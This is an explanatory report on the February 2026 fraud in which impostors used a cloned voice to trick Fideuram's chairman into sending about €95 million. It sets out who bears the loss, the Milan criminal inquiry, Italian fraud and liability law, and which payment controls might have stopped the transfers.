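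The €38 million charge is small even beside the private banking division's profit. Fideuram's chief executive, quoted by Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor in August, put that profit at €868 million for the half-year. Intesa Sanpaolo's *Half-yearly report as at 30 June 2026* (2026) gives €840 million in its chart of divisional results, perhaps because the group calculates the figure differently. At either figure, the division earns €38 million in about eight days, and the whole group earns that much in little more than one day.

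If none of the €95 million had come back, the loss after tax would have been about €69 million, or 8 per cent of the division's half-year profit.

### Shareholders, the tax authority and insurers

Intesa owns Fideuram, so Intesa's shareholders ultimately bear the loss. The half-yearly report gives earnings of €0.32 a share, which implies a little over 17 billion shares, so €38 million is about a fifth of a cent per share. Shareholders would have received most of that money, because Intesa plans to pay out 95 per cent of its profit through dividends and share buybacks.

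The Italian state may also bear part of the loss, since Fideuram may be able to deduct it from taxable profit. At a tax rate of 27.5 per cent, deducting a loss of €39.5 million would reduce the bank's tax bill by almost €11 million. If investigators later recover the missing money, the bank would normally owe tax on what it gets back.

No outlet has reported an insurance claim or payout, or said whether Fideuram had a policy covering this kind of fraud. Large banks commonly buy crime insurance, but traditional policies cover break-ins, forgery and dishonest staff. At Fideuram, honest executives ordered the payments themselves, which gives an insurer grounds to refuse a claim.

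American courts have disagreed about whether insurance covers transfers that employees were tricked into making. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that an insurer had to cover Medidata, a software company whose staff sent about $4.8 million abroad after receiving emails that appeared to come from its president. In 2016 another appeals court rejected a claim by the oil company Apache because it considered the fraudulent email only incidental to a transfer the company had authorised. Neither ruling binds an Italian court, and the result depends heavily on the policy's wording.

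Insurers now sell separate cover for payments a company is tricked into making. Its limit is often far below that of a bank's main crime cover, and some policies apply only if the company first confirmed the request by calling a number it already had. Such a condition would seriously weaken any claim by Fideuram, since no published account mentions a call to the real Messina before the money left. Insurance may have paid for some of the loss, but probably not all of it.

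If an insurer has paid, Fideuram may not keep everything that investigators recover later, because an insurer normally takes over the victim's claim to the stolen money, up to the amount it paid.

### Clients' money

The €95 million left the bank's own coffers, according to Avico, and no report describes a payment from a client's account.

Most of the assets Fideuram manages are investments that belong to its clients. Italian law requires the bank to keep these separate from its own assets, so that the bank's creditors cannot claim them. A loss in the bank's treasury does not reduce the value of a client's funds or shares.

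Money in a current account becomes the bank's to use, and the bank owes the client the same amount. Some of the €95 million may therefore have come from clients' deposits, but Fideuram still owes those clients their full balances. They would lose money only if the bank could no longer pay.

The Intesa Sanpaolo half-yearly report shows about €1.65 billion of capital assigned to the private banking division to absorb losses. Even the full €95 million would have used up less than 6 per cent of it.

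## What are prosecutors investigating?

Prosecutors in Milan are trying to identify the people who deceived Fideuram and to trace the money that is still missing. Their one known suspect is a 48-year-old Israeli whom they link to about €4 million of it. No outlet has reported an arrest or a charge. Fideuram's executives are not suspects. The same office is also investigating frauds on two other Italian banks but has not linked them to the Fideuram fraud.

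### The Milan case

The prosecutors are Barbara Benzi and Alfonso Serritiello, and Eugenio Fusco coordinates their work, according to il Giornale. They are working with the carabinieri, a military force that also does ordinary police work. In Italy, prosecutors direct the police in criminal inquiries. Judge Sonia Mancini signed the May seizure decree.

The criminal complaint from Fideuram's lawyer may have been legally necessary. In 2024 Italy's parliament added a form of aggravated fraud to the criminal code for frauds committed remotely with digital tools that help hide who is behind them. The Fideuram case fits that description well, but prosecutors can pursue this form only if the victim files a complaint, normally within three months of learning of the crime. Fideuram's deadline would have been in late May. Other forms of aggravated fraud need no complaint, and it is not clear which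 form the prosecutors chose.

The complaint also gives the bank a role in the case. As the injured party, it can ask how the inquiry is going, object if the prosecutors want to close it, and claim damages from the defendants at trial.

The decree shows that a judge found the allegation of fraud credible, but it is weaker evidence against the suspect. A judge can order this kind of seizure if a crime seems to have occurred and the money is connected to it. To put someone in custody before trial, the judge would need serious evidence against that person.

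Italian press reports describe cooperation with prosecutors in Lisbon through Eurojust, the EU agency for judicial cooperation. Every member state posts a prosecutor, judge or police officer to Eurojust's headquarters in The Hague, which helps prosecutors in Milan quickly find the right counterpart in Lisbon. Eurojust cannot freeze an account itself, so the Portuguese authorities had to carry out the Italian order.

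Milan prosecutors have also asked other countries for help. In every EU country except Denmark and Ireland, they can obtain bank records with a European Investigation Order. That includes Malta, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, where some of the money went. The receiving country normally has 30 days to decide whether to recognise the order and another 90 to carry it out. Requests to Canada or Hong Kong depend on separate agreements and have no comparable deadlines.

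### Under investigation but not charged

Italian newspapers call the suspect an *indagato*, a person under investigation. Prosecutors add a person's name to their register of reported crimes once they have some indication that the person was involved. A 2022 reform made clear that an entry cannot by itself harm someone's position in civil or administrative matters. The entry gives the suspect the right to a lawyer and the right to remain silent, and it starts a time limit on the inquiry. When the inquiry ends, the prosecutors either seek a trial or ask a judge to close the case.

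For this type of crime, prosecutors generally have a year from the day they enter a suspect's name, and a judge can extend that once, by up to six months, if the case is complex. The suspect's name was already in the May decree, so the first year will end by May 2027 at the latest. No new suspect or court decision had come to light by early December 2026, but this is only weak evidence that the case has stalled, because prosecutors are still well within the time limit and investigations at this stage are largely secret.

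### Fraud or computer fraud?

Reports disagree about the suspected crime. One of the two people who spoke to Reuters called it computer fraud. Zazoom's *Indagato un israeliano per la truffa all'ex presidente di banca Fideuram* (2026), which carries the opening of an article from the news site Open, lists the offences as aggravated fraud and impersonation. Zazoom's *Una telefonata dall'ad di Intesa* (2026), an excerpt from il Fatto Quotidiano, also lists aggravated fraud.

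In Italian law these are separate crimes. Ordinary fraud, in Article 640 of the criminal code, has four parts:

- The offender uses tricks or deception.
- Someone forms a false belief as a result.
- That person then does something that costs them, or someone they act for, money or property.
- The offender or someone else makes an unjust profit.

The basic offence carries six months to three years in prison, and the aggravated forms one to five years.

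Under Article 640-ter, someone who profits by altering how a computer system works or by interfering with its data without permission commits computer fraud, even if no one is fooled. For example, a thief who logs in to a stranger's bank account with a stolen password and transfers the money out commits computer fraud, because the bank's system carries out the order without an employee having to be convinced.

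At Fideuram, Molesini believed the fake Messina and the fake lawyer, and the finance director then ordered the payments through the bank's own systems. That is ordinary fraud, even though the fraudsters used WhatsApp and an AI model. Aggravated fraud is therefore the more likely offence, and Reuters' source may have used "computer fraud" loosely, as many people do, to mean any fraud committed with a computer. Prosecutors may also be considering both offences, for instance if they suspect that someone broke into an email account to prepare the deception.

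Impersonation is a lesser crime, with a maximum sentence of one year. It covers anyone who deceives others by posing as someone else to gain something or cause harm, so pretending to be Messina would be enough.

The use of a voice clone could increase the sentence. A law on artificial intelligence that took effect in October 2025 lets a judge add up to a third to the penalty when the offender used AI in an insidious way, or when AI made it harder for the victim to defend itself. Cloning a voice to persuade a chairman to send €95 million seems to meet both conditions. None of the reports lists the use of AI as an aggravating circumstance among the accusations.

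Proving that the voice was AI-generated could be difficult. The call came over WhatsApp, according to il Fatto Quotidiano as excerpted by Zazoom, and WhatsApp encrypts calls and does not record them. Unless someone made a recording, prosecutors may have little beyond Molesini's memory of how the lawyer sounded, and a good human mimic might have sounded the same. Files on a fraudster's computer would be much better evidence, but investigators would have to find it first. The basic fraud charge doesn't require proof that AI was used, since deceiving someone with an imitated voice is fraud however the offender produced the voice.

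### The suspect and the €4 million

The decree accuses the suspect of acting with persons unknown. Almost €4 million of the stolen money reached him as cryptocurrency, according to Zazoom's excerpt from Open. It arrived through the chain of EU accounts, a Canadian platform and two Bitcoin wallets that investigators had traced. Il Fatto Quotidiano calls him an IT specialist, and Reuters reports that the foreign national under investigation lives outside Europe.

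Corriere della Sera doubts that the identity is real. Banks and payment companies have to check who their customers are, so tracing accounts usually leads to a name. But criminals open accounts with stolen or forged documents, or pay someone to open them, so the name may belong to a person who has never heard of Fideuram. If the documents were false, the age, nationality and perhaps occupation reported in the newspapers could be false too.

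Anyone can follow payments between the Bitcoin wallets, because Bitcoin records every transaction publicly, but the record contains no names. Investigators usually connect a wallet with a person through an exchange that checked its customer's documents, but those documents may be fake too.

Even if the suspect's identity is real, €4 million is only about a tenth of the money still missing. The suspect may have been one of several people who received a share, or may have supplied accounts to the people running the deception. Whoever spent days imitating Messina's way of writing to a chairman did not necessarily move the money afterwards.

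Prosecutors accuse the suspect of the fraud itself rather than of laundering the proceeds, so they presumably think he was involved before the money left Fideuram. In Italian law, money laundering applies to people who took no part in the original crime, and it carries four to twelve years in prison, far more than aggravated fraud. Laundering would have been the natural accusation if prosecutors believed he had only handled the proceeds. This is only a working theory, and they can change the accusation as they learn more.

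Bringing him to trial would be hard. If he lives in Israel, Italy could ask for his extradition, since both countries belong to the European Convention on Extradition. Israel extradites its own citizens, but those who lived there at the time of the crime can normally serve their sentence in Israel. If nobody can find him, an Italian judge generally cannot try him unless it is clear that he knows about the case or is deliberately avoiding it. If he turns out to be an invented person, the prosecutors would have no one to try and would have to start again from the accounts.

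### Why the executives are not suspects

Reuters' sources said in September that neither Molesini nor any other Fideuram executive was under investigation. Il Post reports the same about Molesini, and il Giornale mentions only one name in the register for this case. The decree's phrase "persons unknown" is also consistent with this, since it would not normally describe a bank's chairman or finance director.

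One would expect this from the way the law defines fraud. The crime requires someone to be deceived into acting, and at Fideuram those people were Molesini and the finance director. The thieves used them to get the money and could not have committed the fraud without them. Article 48 of the criminal code applies the same principle to crimes in general. If someone commits what would otherwise be a crime because another person deceived them about the facts, the deceiver is responsible for it.

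Fideuram is the injured party in the criminal case because it lost the money. Newspapers call Molesini the victim of the fraud, which is true in the ordinary sense. Italian courts accept that one person can be deceived and another suffer the loss, as often happens when a fraudster tricks a company's employee.

An executive would be an accomplice only if he knew that the request was false, or accepted a real risk that it was and went ahead anyway. Italian law punishes negligence as a crime only where a statute expressly provides for it, and none does for fraud, embezzlement or the offence of directors who deliberately damage their company while pursuing an interest of their own. A chairman who carelessly fails to question an unfamiliar phone number may still have to answer to his employer or a civil court.

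In practice, investigators use deceived people as witnesses. The same prosecutors' office did so after the 2025 fake-minister fraud on Massimo Moratti. Espansione TV's *Truffa del falso Crosetto sentiti imprenditori e staff* (2025), an ANSA news agency report, says investigators took statements from the industrialist Marco Tronchetti Provera and everyone else who had spoken directly to the fake minister, a fake general or their supposed staff.

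Molesini could provide similar evidence about the voice, the wording of the messages and the order they arrived in. The finance director could explain how the instructions reached the treasury. Neither Reuters nor il Giornale reports whether prosecutors have questioned them. A witness must answer truthfully, but if the answers suggest the witness committed a crime, the questioner must stop and warn them that they may become a suspect. What they said before the warning cannot be used against them.

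The executives' position could change if evidence emerged that someone inside the bank had helped. The fraudsters knew which lawyer Molesini would trust, and they knew to prepare the finance director before the chairman called. They could have learned this from an insider or from stolen emails, and some of it was easy to find in public sources. No outlet has reported that the prosecutors suspect an insider.

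### The frauds on two other banks

The day after Corriere's story, il Giornale reported that the Milan office was also investigating frauds of about €24 million and €2 million against two other banks. La Stampa identifies the victims as Banca Ifis, a bank based near Venice that lends mainly to businesses, and a cooperative bank. Zazoom's excerpt from il Fatto Quotidiano also mentions a Milan file on Banca Ifis. BusinessOnline's *Altre 2 banche sono state truffate per 26 mln* (2026) leaves out the name because no official source has confirmed it, but the identification is likely correct because two newspapers name the same bank.

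| | Fideuram | Banca Ifis | Cooperative bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2026 | May 2026 | May 2026, according to BusinessOnline |
| Money sent | About €95 million | About €24 million | About €2 million |
| Where some of it was found | China and Portugal | Barcelona | Croatia |
| Prosecutors | Barbara Benzi and Alfonso Serritiello | Enrico Pavone | Barbara Benzi |

A manager at Ifis approved payments of more than €23.8 million after receiving messages from an email account that appeared to belong to a colleague, BusinessOnline reports. The money moved through Spain, Singapore, Hong Kong and Bahrain. Another Milan judge, Sara Cipolla, then ordered a seizure at a bank in Barcelona. Less is known about the cooperative bank, although il Giornale says voice cloning was central to both frauds.

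It is doubtful that the Ifis fraudsters used a cloned voice. BusinessOnline points out that the published account of that case describes an email, and that not every source reports a cloned voice in all three frauds. Journalists covering three similar cases on the same day could easily have applied the most striking detail of one to all of them. The older frauds on companies showed that an email from a supposed colleague can be enough to deceive the victim.

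Accounts also differ on how much the two banks recovered. Zazoom's *Non solo Fideuram* (2026), another excerpt from il Fatto Quotidiano, reports that almost all the money came back to both banks, while Il Giornale reports only partial recoveries. Some of the difference may come from counting frozen money as recovered, as happened with Fideuram's money in Portugal. Il Giornale's version is safer for now because no outlet gives an exact figure for how much money was returned from Barcelona or Croatia.

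Both banks reported the crimes themselves, and both inquiries have suspects, whom il Giornale does not name. Il Giornale describes the Ifis manager as the fraudsters' target, which suggests that prosecutors see her much as they see Molesini. It does not report whether she kept her job or whether anyone at the cooperative bank faced discipline.

The Ifis fraud took place in May, so a warning from Fideuram in March would have reached Ifis in time. But it might not have helped a manager who was expecting a suspicious phone call and instead received an ordinary-looking email.

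Il Giornale and il Fatto Quotidiano both report that prosecutors have not connected the three cases. All three victims were banks, the frauds took place within about three months of each other, and money from Fideuram and Ifis went through Hong Kong. But many kinds of fraudsters use Hong Kong, a major financial centre, and CEO fraud is common enough that several groups could be attempting it at once. The methods also differed, as the Ifis fraudsters imitated a colleague inside the bank, while those at Fideuram imitated the parent company's chief executive and an outside lawyer.

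Benzi is working on both the Fideuram and cooperative bank cases, so she is well placed to notice a shared account or phone number, which would be a much better reason to connect them than a similar method.

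## Which payment controls failed, and what has the bank changed?

Neither Fideuram nor Intesa Sanpaolo has announced any change to its payment controls since the fraud. No one has published the rules that applied in February, so outsiders cannot tell whether the executives broke them, found a gap in them or followed them. The clearest failure is that nobody seems to have called the real Carlo Messina before paying.

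The lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that the bank has changed nothing. A bank that loses tens of millions this way will almost certainly review who can release a payment. It also has good reason to keep the result private, because a fraudster who knows that payments above a certain sum need a second approver can ask for smaller ones. Supervisors can also order a bank to tighten its controls without telling the public. The annual reports for 2026, due in the spring of 2027, may give the first public sign of a change, though they usually describe controls in general terms.

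### The chain of approval and the alarm

Molesini gave the instruction and the finance director carried it out. Il Giornale mentions nobody else who had to agree, but Reuters writes that the chairman instructed "his finance department", so other people may have taken part. In most banks one employee enters a payment and another releases it, so several people probably handled the eleven transfers. It is not known how many had to sign, how much the finance director could approve alone, or whether Fideuram's chief executive, Lino Mainolfi, knew about the payments.

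The seizure decree may not cover these questions either. It is five pages long, according to Zazoom's excerpt from il Fatto Quotidiano, and a judge deciding whether to freeze money has little need to study the victim's approval rules.

Williams describes the finance director as head of both finance and treasury. If Fideuram relied on its finance department to check the treasury's payments, the same person would have been in charge of both making and checking them. The Bank of Italy requires banks to separate the staff who carry out transactions from those who control them, so there should have been an independent check, perhaps in the risk department.

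Il Giornale says Fideuram's internal controls raised the alarm, while Williams credits a warning from BPI, though both place the alarm after money had left. Both may be right. Williams mentions internal checks immediately after the warning, so BPI's message may have prompted Fideuram's staff to look again at payments they had not questioned. The bank could also have found the fraud through routine work, since banks reconcile their accounts and measure their available cash every day, and either task could reveal an unexplained outflow of tens of millions.

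Neither account gives the time at which BPI, another bank, questioned the earlier transfers. It is therefore unclear whether Fideuram staff had this warning when they released that day's four payments to Hong Kong, which totalled €42.565 million.

Stopping the Wednesday payments would not have reduced the final loss much, because the money sent to Hong Kong was returned. An alarm on Tuesday night would have helped mainly by letting the bank act sooner on the Portuguese accounts. An alarm on Monday night would have limited the loss to the first payment of €4.98 million. To reduce the loss substantially, a control had to work before the first payment or within about a day of it.

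### Could the chairman order the transfers?

Under the Bank of Italy's governance rules, a bank's chairman should not normally order payments. Circular 285 of 2013, the central bank's main rulebook for Italian banks, requires the chairman to be non-executive and not to perform management functions, even informally. It makes the chairman responsible for the proper working of the board and for a balance of power between the chief executive and the other directors.

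Arranging eleven transfers for an acquisition looks very much like a management function, though there may have been an exception for emergencies. Many Italian banks' articles of association let the chairman make urgent decisions in place of the board, often on a proposal from the chief executive, and report them at the next meeting. It is unclear whether Fideuram's articles do, and no outlet has reported that Mainolfi made such a proposal or that the board heard about the deal.

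Chairmen also commonly have the power to represent the bank, so a contract they sign binds it. Article 2384 of the Italian civil code generally prevents a company from escaping such a contract by citing internal limits on the signatory's powers. This rule protects outsiders who deal with the company honestly, but it does not give a chairman the right to decide alone how to spend the bank's money.

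The forged power of attorney should not have removed the need for Fideuram's own officers to approve its payments. A real one could have allowed the lawyer to act for Intesa, but Fideuram is a separate company.

The fake chief executive's message to the finance director may have appeared to supply the executive approval that a chairman could not give. If the impostor claimed to be Mainolfi, the director could have exposed the fraud by speaking to the real Mainolfi, who worked at the same bank. If the impostor used Messina's name again, the approval appeared to come from the parent, and the director would have needed to call Intesa to check it.

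Habit may have mattered as much as the formal rules. Molesini was Fideuram's chief executive until 2020, and for five years staff had rightly treated his requests as instructions. Some may have kept doing so after he became chairman.

A rule forbidding the treasury to take payment orders from non-executive directors would have stopped the request as it was made, but not a similar fraud aimed at Mainolfi, who had executive powers.

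### Dual authorization

Dual authorization requires two people to approve a payment before the bank sends it. It works well against simple mistakes and against a dishonest employee, who needs an accomplice. Its value against deception depends on whether the second person examines the request or relies on the first person's judgment.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of two approvers misses one fraud in ten. If they judge independently, both miss the same fraud one time in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). If the second approver always trusts the first, the rate stays at one in ten. If the second trusts the first half the time and checks properly otherwise, they miss about one fraud in eighteen (0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.055), so the second approval loses half its benefit.

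The February fraud was close to the case in which the second approver always trusts the first, because the finance director had no independent information. If Fideuram required two signatures, it may well have obtained them. More signatures from the director's own staff would probably have added little, since they would have relied on the director too.

A second approver would have been more useful with a separate source of information. Someone in the risk department could have asked for the purchase contract, the board's approval and the name of the bank that Intesa was supposedly buying. A bank takeover normally requires a supervisor's approval, which in the euro area comes from the European Central Bank, and buyers do not usually pay before getting it. These requests would have tested the story, though the fraudsters had already forged a power of attorney and might have forged more documents.

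The second approver must also be able to refuse. A treasury employee who stops the chairman's payment risks annoying two senior people, and may expect no thanks if the deal is real. A bank can reduce that pressure by letting the risk department block a payment without the finance director's consent.

A fraud also succeeded at Banca Ifis, where a deceived manager authorised the payments. If anyone else had to approve them, their approval did not stop the fraud either.

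### Call-back verification

In call-back verification, an employee confirms a request by calling the supposed sender on a number already on file. The employee must not use a number in the message or accept a call that the sender arranges. To pass this check, a fraudster would have to control the real person's phone as well as imitate them.

Calling back on a known number is the control that would most clearly have stopped the February transfers. One call to Messina's usual number would probably have ended the fraud on the first day, and a call to A&O Shearman's switchboard could have done the same.

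A call-back rule has to specify whom to call. Calling Molesini would not have helped, because he really had given the order. The finance director needed to reach Messina, who had supposedly made the request, or someone at the parent company who could speak for him.

The confirmation call works better if the employee who makes it has not spoken to the supposed sender and has no discretion to skip it. By the time the payments reached the treasury, Molesini was convinced and thought he had to protect a secret. Most treasury clerks would be reluctant to call the chief executive of Italy's largest bank to check that a request came from him, so Intesa could name a few people in its own treasury who can confirm such requests at any hour.

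The 2024 fraud in Hong Kong shows why the person checking a payment must choose the channel. The employee there had doubts until the fraudsters dispelled them in a video conference they had arranged. The lawyer's call reassured Molesini in the same way.

An Intesa Sanpaolo leaflet describes criminals who pose as the bank's anti-fraud staff and persuade people to move their savings to a supposedly safe account. It rightly tells customers to hang up and contact the bank directly, or to ask someone they trust for help. The bank's broader customer guide, *Digital Security*, warns them about unknown phone numbers. It is not known whether the group had given its own executives a similar rule for requests from the parent company.

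### Can people recognise a cloned voice?

Molesini made one informal check when he recognised the lawyer's voice. Two studies published in 2025 suggest this was a poor test.

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid tested how well people could distinguish real speakers from their AI clones. When participants heard a real voice and its clone, they judged the two to be the same person about 80 per cent of the time. When they heard a single clip and had to decide whether it was real, they correctly identified AI voices about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

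In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Nadine Lavan and colleagues (2025) asked listeners to label voices as human or AI-generated. Each set contained 80 voices, half of them human. Listeners judged 58 per cent of the voice clones to be human, compared with 62 per cent of the real human voices. For AI voices that did not copy a particular person, the figure was 41 per cent.

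The two rates, 58 and 62 per cent, are so close that a human-sounding voice is very weak evidence that a caller is genuine. If an executive starts out thinking the caller is equally likely to be genuine or a clone, hearing a human-sounding voice raises the chance that the caller is genuine from 50 per cent to 62 ÷ (62 + 58), or about 52 per cent.

These results do not apply exactly to Molesini's call. He knew the lawyer personally, and people are generally better at recognising familiar voices than strangers'. A live conversation also gives a listener more chances to notice an odd answer or a delay than a short recording does. But the participants knew that some of the voices might be artificial, while Molesini had no such warning. Phone calls can also hide small flaws in the sound, and voice-cloning software has improved since the researchers made their recordings.

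Recordings of the lawyer's voice may have been easy to obtain. Il Post points out that fraudsters can build a clone from interviews, conferences and company videos posted online. Senior bankers and partners at large law firms appear in such recordings as part of their work, so a bank cannot realistically stop criminals from getting them. Training staff to listen for flaws may help a little for now, but it is safer never to accept a voice as authorisation for a payment.

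### Checks on new payees

The companies in Portugal and Hong Kong were presumably new to Fideuram's treasury. Before paying a company for the first time, a bank can look up who owns it, when it was founded and what it does, and ask why it should receive the money. Sellers of banks are usually other financial groups, investment funds or public bodies, so an employee checking the first payment would have had good reason to ask how a Portuguese company called Vertentarticulada fitted into the purchase of an international bank. The fraudsters might have replied that it was a vehicle set up to keep the deal secret, which does happen in real acquisitions, so the employee would still have needed to confirm the answer with Intesa.

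Advice on email fraud often covers a different situation from the one at Fideuram. *Business E-mail Compromise (BEC)*, a leaflet from another Italian bank, Banco Desio, describes criminals who get into a company's email and change the bank details in payment messages. It recommends that businesses distrust urgent requests, check the sender's address and verify any change to payment details. Distrusting urgent requests would have helped at Fideuram. But if the companies were new payees, there were no earlier bank details to compare with the ones in the emails.

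Since 9 October 2025, EU law has required banks in the euro area to offer a payee-name check called verification of payee. Before a customer authorises a transfer, their bank sends the payee's name and account number (IBAN) to the receiving bank, which replies that they match, nearly match or do not match. The customer can then decide whether to continue.

The check would not have covered the four payments to Hong Kong. The obligation applies to euro transfers between payment providers in the EU, and EU law cannot require a bank in China or Hong Kong to answer a request about its customers. Hong Kong banks do not use IBANs, and international payments usually pass through one or more intermediary banks, outside the system European banks use for these checks.

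Portugal is in the euro area, but the check may not have applied there either. The regulation excludes payments sent through large-value systems such as T2, which the euro area's central banks run. A €4.98 million payment from a bank's treasury could easily have gone through such a system. A business that sends several payments in one file can also opt out of the check.

Even if Fideuram did run the check on the Portuguese payments, the payments would probably have passed. The check is meant to catch an account that belongs to someone other than the named payee. The false law firm's emails supplied both the company names and the account details, and the first payment did reach an account in Vertentarticulada's name. The check would have confirmed that the money was going to that company, but not whether the company had any connection to Intesa.

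A matching name is even less reassuring if the account itself is fraudulent. Italy's financial intelligence unit, UIF (2026), reported finding accounts in the names of invented people and of real people who knew nothing about them. A payment to these accounts can still pass a name check if the payer enters the name the receiving bank has on record. UIF also found criminals using generative AI and a growing number of deepfakes (realistic artificial recordings or images).

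### Limits and delays

A banking group can require a subsidiary to get the parent's approval for payments above a set sum. This control would have been particularly useful against the February fraud, because the false request relied on Intesa's name. Whoever approved large payments at Intesa would have had to ask which deal the money was for.

The size of the transfers affects how well such a limit would have worked. The table breaks down the amounts in Williams's account by day.

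| Day | Payments | Total | Average payment | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 23 February | 1 | €4.98 million | €4.98 million | €4.98 million |
| Tuesday 24 February | 6 | About €47.6 million | About €7.9 million | About €52.6 million |
| Wednesday 25 February | 4 | €42.565 million | About €10.6 million | €95.18 million |

The first payment was just under €5 million, a round figure at which a bank might set an approval limit. The fraudsters may have known or guessed that Fideuram had a limit there, or chosen the amount because it looked less artificial than a round number. If Fideuram had such a limit, it did not stop the later payments, which averaged almost €8 million on Tuesday.

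A limit on the running total is much harder to avoid than a limit on each payment, which fraudsters can get around by dividing the money into smaller sums. For example, if Fideuram had needed Intesa's approval to send more than €10 million a week to new payees, the transfers would have stopped on Tuesday with no more than €10 million gone.

But the parent has to give its approval through a channel that fraudsters cannot imitate. Molesini believed that the head of Intesa had already approved the whole operation, and under a loose rule he might have told the treasury so. The parent's own staff would need to enter the approval in a payment system that both banks use, and a WhatsApp message or a letter should not count.

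Banks can also delay the first payment to a new payee, for instance by a day. But delaying every transfer equally would not have given Fideuram any more time between BPI's warning and the last transfer, because BPI could question only payments it had received. Its warning came two days after the first transfer. If Fideuram had held every transfer for a day, the first money would have reached Portugal on Tuesday and the warning might have come on Thursday, by which time the final payments would also have been leaving.

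A delay helps if someone uses it to check the payment. During the day's wait, the system could alert the risk department or the parent's treasury, and an employee could make the call-back. The wait also gives the people involved time to reconsider, or to happen to speak to the executive whom the fraudster is imitating. The bank could instead release one payment and hold the rest until the parent has confirmed the deal. This would have limited the loss to €4.98 million, provided the confirmation really came from Intesa.

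### Would stricter checks hold up real deals?

Banks sometimes have good reasons to move money fast. A bank's treasury may have to send collateral to a clearing house within hours, and the bank can be in default if it misses the deadline. A buyer may lose an acquisition by paying late. Strict checks on every payment would be expensive, and staff who approve hundreds of harmless requests tend to stop reading them carefully.

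Most urgent treasury payments go to clearing houses and other banks whose account details are already on file. A bank can let these through and reserve the strictest checks for payments that are large, go to new payees and fall outside its ordinary business. Fideuram's treasury probably makes few such payments a year. The February payments would have met all three conditions.

The checks need not take long. A call to the parent takes minutes if the right person is available. Even a full day's delay to a €95 million payment would cost only about €6,500 in interest at an annual rate of 2.5 per cent. The bank could delay about 6,000 such payments by a day before the lost interest equalled the €39.5 million still missing. Losing a deal altogether could cost far more, but large acquisitions usually take weeks or months to negotiate and the parties know the payment date in advance, so the bank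 can check the payees before then.

Secrecy is a harder problem than speed, because an executive may reasonably fear that a call to the wrong person will leak an acquisition. But the EU's Market Abuse Regulation already requires a listed company to keep a list of everyone working for it who has access to inside information, and to have them acknowledge their legal duties in writing. This requirement may be one reason the fraudsters' confidentiality agreement seemed normal to Molesini. If the deal had been real and important enough to affect the share price, someone at Intesa would have kept such a list and could have confirmed to Fideuram that the deal existed without revealing anything else about it.

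A bank could miss a good deal because a check took too long or the only person who could confirm the payment was on a plane. It can reduce that risk by naming deputies, but if it also lets a senior executive waive the check in an emergency, it gives fraudsters a reason to impersonate that executive and fake an emergency.

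## When can a deceived executive be held responsible?

Under Italian law, the owner of a bank can remove a deceived director at any time. Making the director pay for the loss is harder, because he must have breached a duty and the breach must have caused the loss. The dispute is usually about whether a careful person in the same job would have checked before paying, since being deceived is not in itself a breach. Executives lost their jobs after similar frauds at the Austrian aircraft supplier FACC and the cinema company Pathé in the Netherlands, and one from each company later won in court, at least in part.

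### Removing a director

Article 2383 of the Civil Code lets shareholders remove a director at any time, but a director removed without just cause is entitled to compensation. Pisapia (2015), in *Appunti in tema di revoca di amministratori di società per azioni*, distinguishes subjective just cause, which is a failing by the director, from objective just cause, which arises from other things, such as events that make it unreasonable to keep the director on. Shareholders' loss of confidence does not count as just cause unless facts support it.

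The compensation is usually the pay for the rest of the director's term. An article by Commercialisti Brescia, the accountants' association of Brescia, describes a 2018 decision by Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation. A removed director had demanded more but received €185,000 in lost pay. The company had tried to add reasons for the removal during the lawsuit, which the court does not allow because shareholders must give their reasons in the resolution itself. Some companies' articles of association exclude compensation. *Revoca dell'amministratore* (Autelitano, 2024) discusses a Milan judgment on such a clause.

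Removing a chairman after a fraud like the one at Fideuram would therefore cost little. If he had a year left to serve, the bank would risk little more than a year's fees, compared with a loss of about €39.5 million. The resolution to remove him could be more awkward, since the shareholders would have to describe the fraud in writing to show just cause.

### Suing for the loss

Article 2392 of the code, reproduced in a Commercialisti Brescia guide to directors' liability, requires directors to act with the diligence that their role and skills demand. The older text required the general diligence of someone managing another person's affairs, as Fondazione Aristeia's *La responsabilità degli organi di amministrazione nella riforma del diritto societario* explains. Under the current wording, a court can expect more care over payments from a career banker than from an art historian on the same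 board.

Directors who breach their duties are jointly liable, so the company can claim the whole loss from any one of them. The main exception covers tasks the board has given to particular directors. Even then, the other directors remain liable if they knew that something harmful was happening and did nothing to stop it.

Judges do not hold directors liable just because a business decision turned out badly. But according to the headnote of *Cassazione civile, sez. I, 22 giugno 2017, n. 15470*, a court can ask whether the decision was reasonable when the director made it, and whether the director left out the precautions, checks and information that such a decision normally needs. A chairman who overpays for a real bank would probably be protected, but one who pays without checking whether the sale is real might not be.

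The burden of proof also favours the company. Directors' liability to their company is contractual, and lawyers usually infer from this that a director is presumed to be at fault unless the director proves otherwise (Meo 2023, *Onere della prova e inadempimento nell'azione sociale di responsabilità*). The company still has to prove its loss and that the breach caused it.

Under Article 2393, the shareholders decide whether to sue a director. The board of statutory auditors, a separate body that supervises the directors, can also decide to sue by a two-thirds majority. If shareholders with at least a fifth of the capital vote to sue, the director automatically loses the post. Few executives could pay €39.5 million, so a bank that sues often hopes to recover money from its directors' liability insurer.

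### Dismissing an employee

A finance director is usually an employee, so employment law makes them harder to remove than a chairman. Article 2119 of the Civil Code allows an employer to dismiss someone without notice for just cause, meaning something so serious that the employment cannot continue even temporarily. Courts consider how careless the employee was, how much responsibility the job carried and whether dismissal was proportionate, so a large loss does not decide the case by itself.

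Senior managers in Italy (*dirigenti*) have less protection against dismissal than other employees. Their collective agreements generally require a dismissal to be justified, which is easier for the employer to show than just cause. A bank that has a fair reason to stop trusting its finance director, but no just cause, can end the contract by giving notice or paying for the notice period. If it has no fair reason, it owes an additional sum, usually a number of months' pay.

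Before a disciplinary dismissal, the employer must put the accusation in writing and give the employee five days to answer. It must also act reasonably quickly once it knows the facts. An internal inquiry can justify some delay, but a bank that knew the essential facts in February but made no accusation until December would have trouble explaining the wait.

The bank could also sue the employee for damages. Article 2104 requires employees to work with the diligence the job demands and to follow their superiors' instructions. A finance director could therefore cite the order to pay as a defence, if the person who gave it had the authority to do so.

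### Bonuses and fitness for office

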